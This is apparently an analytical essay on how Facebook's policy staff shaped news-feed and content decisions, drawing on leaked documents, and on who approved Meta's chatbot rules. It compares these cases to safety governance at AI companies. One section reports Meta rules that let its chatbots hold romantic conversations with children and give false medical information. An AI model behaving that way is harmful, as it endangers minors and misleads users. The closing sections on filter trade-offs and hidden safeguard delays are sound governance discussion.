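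### Sparing Sharing

The best-documented dispute began in 2017, when Carlos Gomez Uribe, who had run Netflix's recommendation system, led the news feed's integrity team and wanted to reduce the influence of hyperactive users. Someone who liked, shared or commented on 1,500 posts had more effect on what Facebook promoted than someone who engaged with 15. Hyperactive accounts were also far more partisan than normal ones, and some were on the site for up to 20 hours a day, which suggested that they were bots or were run by people working in shifts.

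Uribe's team proposed a change called Sparing Sharing, which would have reduced the spread of content that these users disproportionately favoured. Facebook's data scientists thought it could also help counter spam and the kind of manipulation Russia had attempted in 2016.

Kaplan and other executives objected that the change might be unfair to enthusiastic but innocent users. He reportedly gave the example of a Girl Scout troop sharing many posts to sell cookies. Kaplan later said that he didn't remember using this example, but that he had worried about publishers with enthusiastic followers.

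Zuckerberg heard both sides in a short meeting. According to people briefed on it, he told the team to go ahead but cut the weighting by 80%. He also asked them not to bring him something like that again. Uribe left within the year, frustrated by what he saw as the executives' narrow focus on American politics. He accepted that, in the United States, proposals like his affected conservatives more, but said the opposite was true in other countries.

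Uribe's team lost this argument, but Kaplan didn't displace the team in the sense used here, because the engineers took part and were given a reason. Facebook's data scientists could also have tested that reason by sampling the hyperactive accounts and counting how many resembled a scout troop and how many resembled a spam operation. If the troops were rare, exempting them might have met the objection without weakening everything else.

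Kaplan told Horwitz and Seetharaman that he and other executives had approved some changes meant to improve civic discussion. He said that when he had blocked proposals, he was trying to bring "discipline, rigor and responsibility" to the process.

### The December 2020 memo

In December 2020 a data scientist who was leaving Facebook posted an internal memo, *Political Influences on Content Policy*. The data scientist wrote that the communications and public-policy teams routinely gave input on enforcing rules, writing new ones and designing algorithms, and that they would "often block changes when they see that they could harm powerful political actors".

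As an example, the author cited changes to group recommendations that decision-makers had vetoed that July. The stated reason was that some political publishers would reach fewer people and might accuse Facebook of bias during the election. Other examples involved publishers that Facebook had designated as repeat offenders for spreading misinformation. In early 2020 policy staff asked for several of these designations to be reconsidered, mostly for large conservative publishers, and Facebook overturned many. One request described a publisher as "extremely sensitive" and willing to complain in public.

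The memo also describes a dispute over a video that Live Action, an anti-abortion page, uploaded in 2019, claiming that abortion is never medically necessary. An outside fact-checker rated the claim false, and Facebook labelled the video accordingly. After Republican senators complained, Facebook told the fact-checkers' professional network that the people behind the rating had ties to advocacy groups. It also reclassified the video as not eligible for fact-checking, under a draft policy that it never formally released. The network upheld the rating but found that the fact-checker should have disclosed those ties. Zuckerberg was allegedly involved in Facebook's decision, according to The Irish Times' *Employees pleaded with Facebook to stop letting politicians bend rules*.

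The senators' complaint about the undisclosed ties was fair. But the medical claim was false regardless of those ties, and Facebook responded by exempting the video instead of finding another fact-checker.

The author wanted a firewall under which policy staff would still manage relationships with governments and explain decisions to them, but not make those decisions. One colleague objected that Facebook was already removing too much speech. Another thought the memo's points were probably right, but feared that following its advice could "hasten our own demise" by provoking governments. The author answered that nobody had shown why doing the right thing would be worse for the company's survival, but admitted to another colleague that the trade-off was hard and the argument was not fully coherent.

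### Reading the leaked documents

The memo was among the documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager on Facebook's civic-integrity team, disclosed in 2021. She disclosed more than 1,300, according to *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues. The documents show that another employee had called for a firewall in September 2020 and reported that director-level staff wanted to formally exclude political considerations from content decisions. A post from August 2019 described how Facebook, to avoid charges of "perceived anti-conservative bias", had dropped a plan to show less low-quality news.

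A Facebook spokesperson had earlier said the company had not built any news-feed changes and then withheld them because of their effect on one party. Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin asked the company about the discrepancy for *Facebook Killed News Feed Fixes Over Fear of Conservative Backlash*, but it declined to comment. Facebook told Politico that public policy was "just one of many groups consulted" and that no team's opinion had more influence than another's. Kaplan had said he consistently pushed for fair treatment of all publishers.

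The leaked documents are better evidence that policy staff could block changes than of how often they did so. Integrity staff who had lost arguments wrote many of the documents. The Wall Street Journal, in a passage quoted by the conservative blog post *Facebook's political maelstrom exposed* (2021), cautioned that the documents it reviewed did not show whether bias influenced Facebook's decisions overall. The Journal also reported that senior employees often restrained junior ones who wanted action against right-wing publishers. Some of what integrity staff called interference may have been ordinary management.

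Policy staff weren't the only obstacle. In 2018 Facebook began ranking posts by how much interaction they would provoke, with a significant comment worth 30 times as much as a like. Part of the formula promoted posts that users were likely to reshare in long chains. Early tests showed that reducing this boost for political and health posts helped limit false content, and Facebook made that change in the spring of 2020.

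Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, proposed extending the change to other subjects. Zuckerberg was open to a test but, by her account, would not launch the extension if it materially reduced the interaction score, Hagey and Horwitz (2021) reported in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*. They mention no objection from a lobbyist in describing this decision. A firewall around the policy department would not have stopped Zuckerberg from rejecting the proposal for commercial reasons.

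Policy executives also defended the company when the documents came out. Nick Clegg, then its vice president of policy and global affairs, wrote the 1,500-word memo that prepared staff for Haugen's accusations, according to The New York Times' *Whistle-Blower to Accuse Facebook of Contributing to Jan. 6 Riot, Memo Says* (2021).

### Meta's chatbot rules

Meta later used a similar mix of departments to approve rules for its AI. Reuters' *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids* (August 2025) revealed an internal document, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", which set out what the company's chatbots could say. It allowed them to hold romantic conversations with children, give false medical information and help users argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people. Reuters reported that Meta's legal, public-policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist,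 had approved the document.

Meta confirmed that the document was authentic. After Reuters asked about it, the company removed the passages on romantic conversations with children and called them "erroneous and inconsistent" with its policies. TechRadar's *Meta’s AI chatbot guidelines leak raises questions about child safety* reported that other contested passages remained at the time, including one that allowed disinformation if the chatbot framed it as fiction. *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails* reported that Meta then added rules for teenagers' use of its chatbots. The new rules don't show whether Meta also changed who approves them.

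Meta's explanation leaves open whether the reviewers missed the passages in a document of about 200 pages or read and accepted them. Either way, having engineers and an ethicist approve it alongside policy staff didn't prevent the mistake. With several departments signing, each may have assumed that another had checked the hard parts.

The reporting doesn't establish who wrote the passages or whether anyone objected, so it would be wrong to blame the policy department in particular. Kaplan was running global affairs at Meta when Reuters reported on the document, but that doesn't show he had seen it. Meta's frontier safety framework was little help here because it covers weapons and cyberattacks.

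### Values and measurements

Policy staff have a fair claim to a say in content rules because people disagree about the values behind them. No experiment can settle when an insult to a politician becomes abuse, and someone who knows the country's politics may judge it better than an engineer. Facebook's Common Ground team, which tried to make political arguments less hostile, wrote in 2018 that some of its own proposals would require the company to "take a moral stance". Testers can measure, by contrast, whether an AI model can break into a simulated computer network, and a lobbyist who dislikes the result has no special authority to change it.

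But many of Facebook's disputes were also about measurements. In 2019 its researchers asked thousands of users to rank abusive posts, and even white conservatives consistently rated attacks on minorities as the most harmful. Yet Facebook's software was detecting comments about white people more aggressively than attacks on any other group. The researchers recommended retuning it, but Facebook's leaders rejected the plan in favour of a "politically neutral" approach, according to Axios' *Facebook sidelined hate speech study* (2021). Choosing neutrality is a value judgment, but whether the software was neutral is partly a factual question, and the researchers had evidence that it wasn't. Facebook did begin a broader overhaul aimed at "the worst of the worst" posts, as The Washington Post's *Facebook is overhauling its hate speech algorithms* reported.

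Facebook's 2017 report on foreign interference is closer to a statement about model risk. Its security researchers had found signs of Russian activity before the 2016 election. After three months of internal debate, the company published a 13-page paper that didn't name Russia and said only that its data did "not contradict" the American government's attribution. Anchorage Daily News' *How conservatives learned to wield power inside Facebook* (2020) cites a person who recalled hearing that naming Russia would anger the administration. Facebook replied that the security team itself had recommended the wording. There was also real doubt about whether the researchers had enough evidence, so either caution about the finding or fear of the White House could explain the wording.

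Values enter AI safety decisions too. Suppose a filter blocks 95 out of 100 requests for help with a dangerous pathogen, but also refuses one in 50 harmless questions from biology students. Testers can measure both rates, but not whether the protection justifies the lost help. Policy staff can reasonably argue about that choice, but they should not report the 95 as 99 or stop testers from trying stronger attacks because the number might fall.

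The comparison with Facebook is weaker in two other ways. Evelyn Douek, a Stanford law professor, told Reuters that letting a user post troubling material differs from producing it. Facebook's policy staff could defend a post by appealing to its author's freedom of speech, but that defence is much weaker when the company's own chatbot writes the words. AI companies' mistakes can also be harder to undo. Facebook can later make a ranking change it wrongly rejected, but a company that publishes a dangerous model's weights can't get every copy back.

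### Vetoes at the AI companies

There is less public evidence about OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the closest parallels are the disputes over research papers. Blocking a paper can keep the public from learning about a risk, but it isn't the same as blocking a safeguard or approving a launch.

On paper, Anthropic's framework gives policy staff no such veto, and OpenAI's leaves final decisions to leaders who can consult any department they like.

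Such rules can't prevent an informal veto. Outsiders learned from leaked documents and former employees how much power Facebook's policy department had, while the company described the department as one voice among many. If a global-affairs executive at an AI company asked to delay a new safeguard until after a Senate vote and the chief executive agreed, the system card could still report every test accurately without mentioning the delay.
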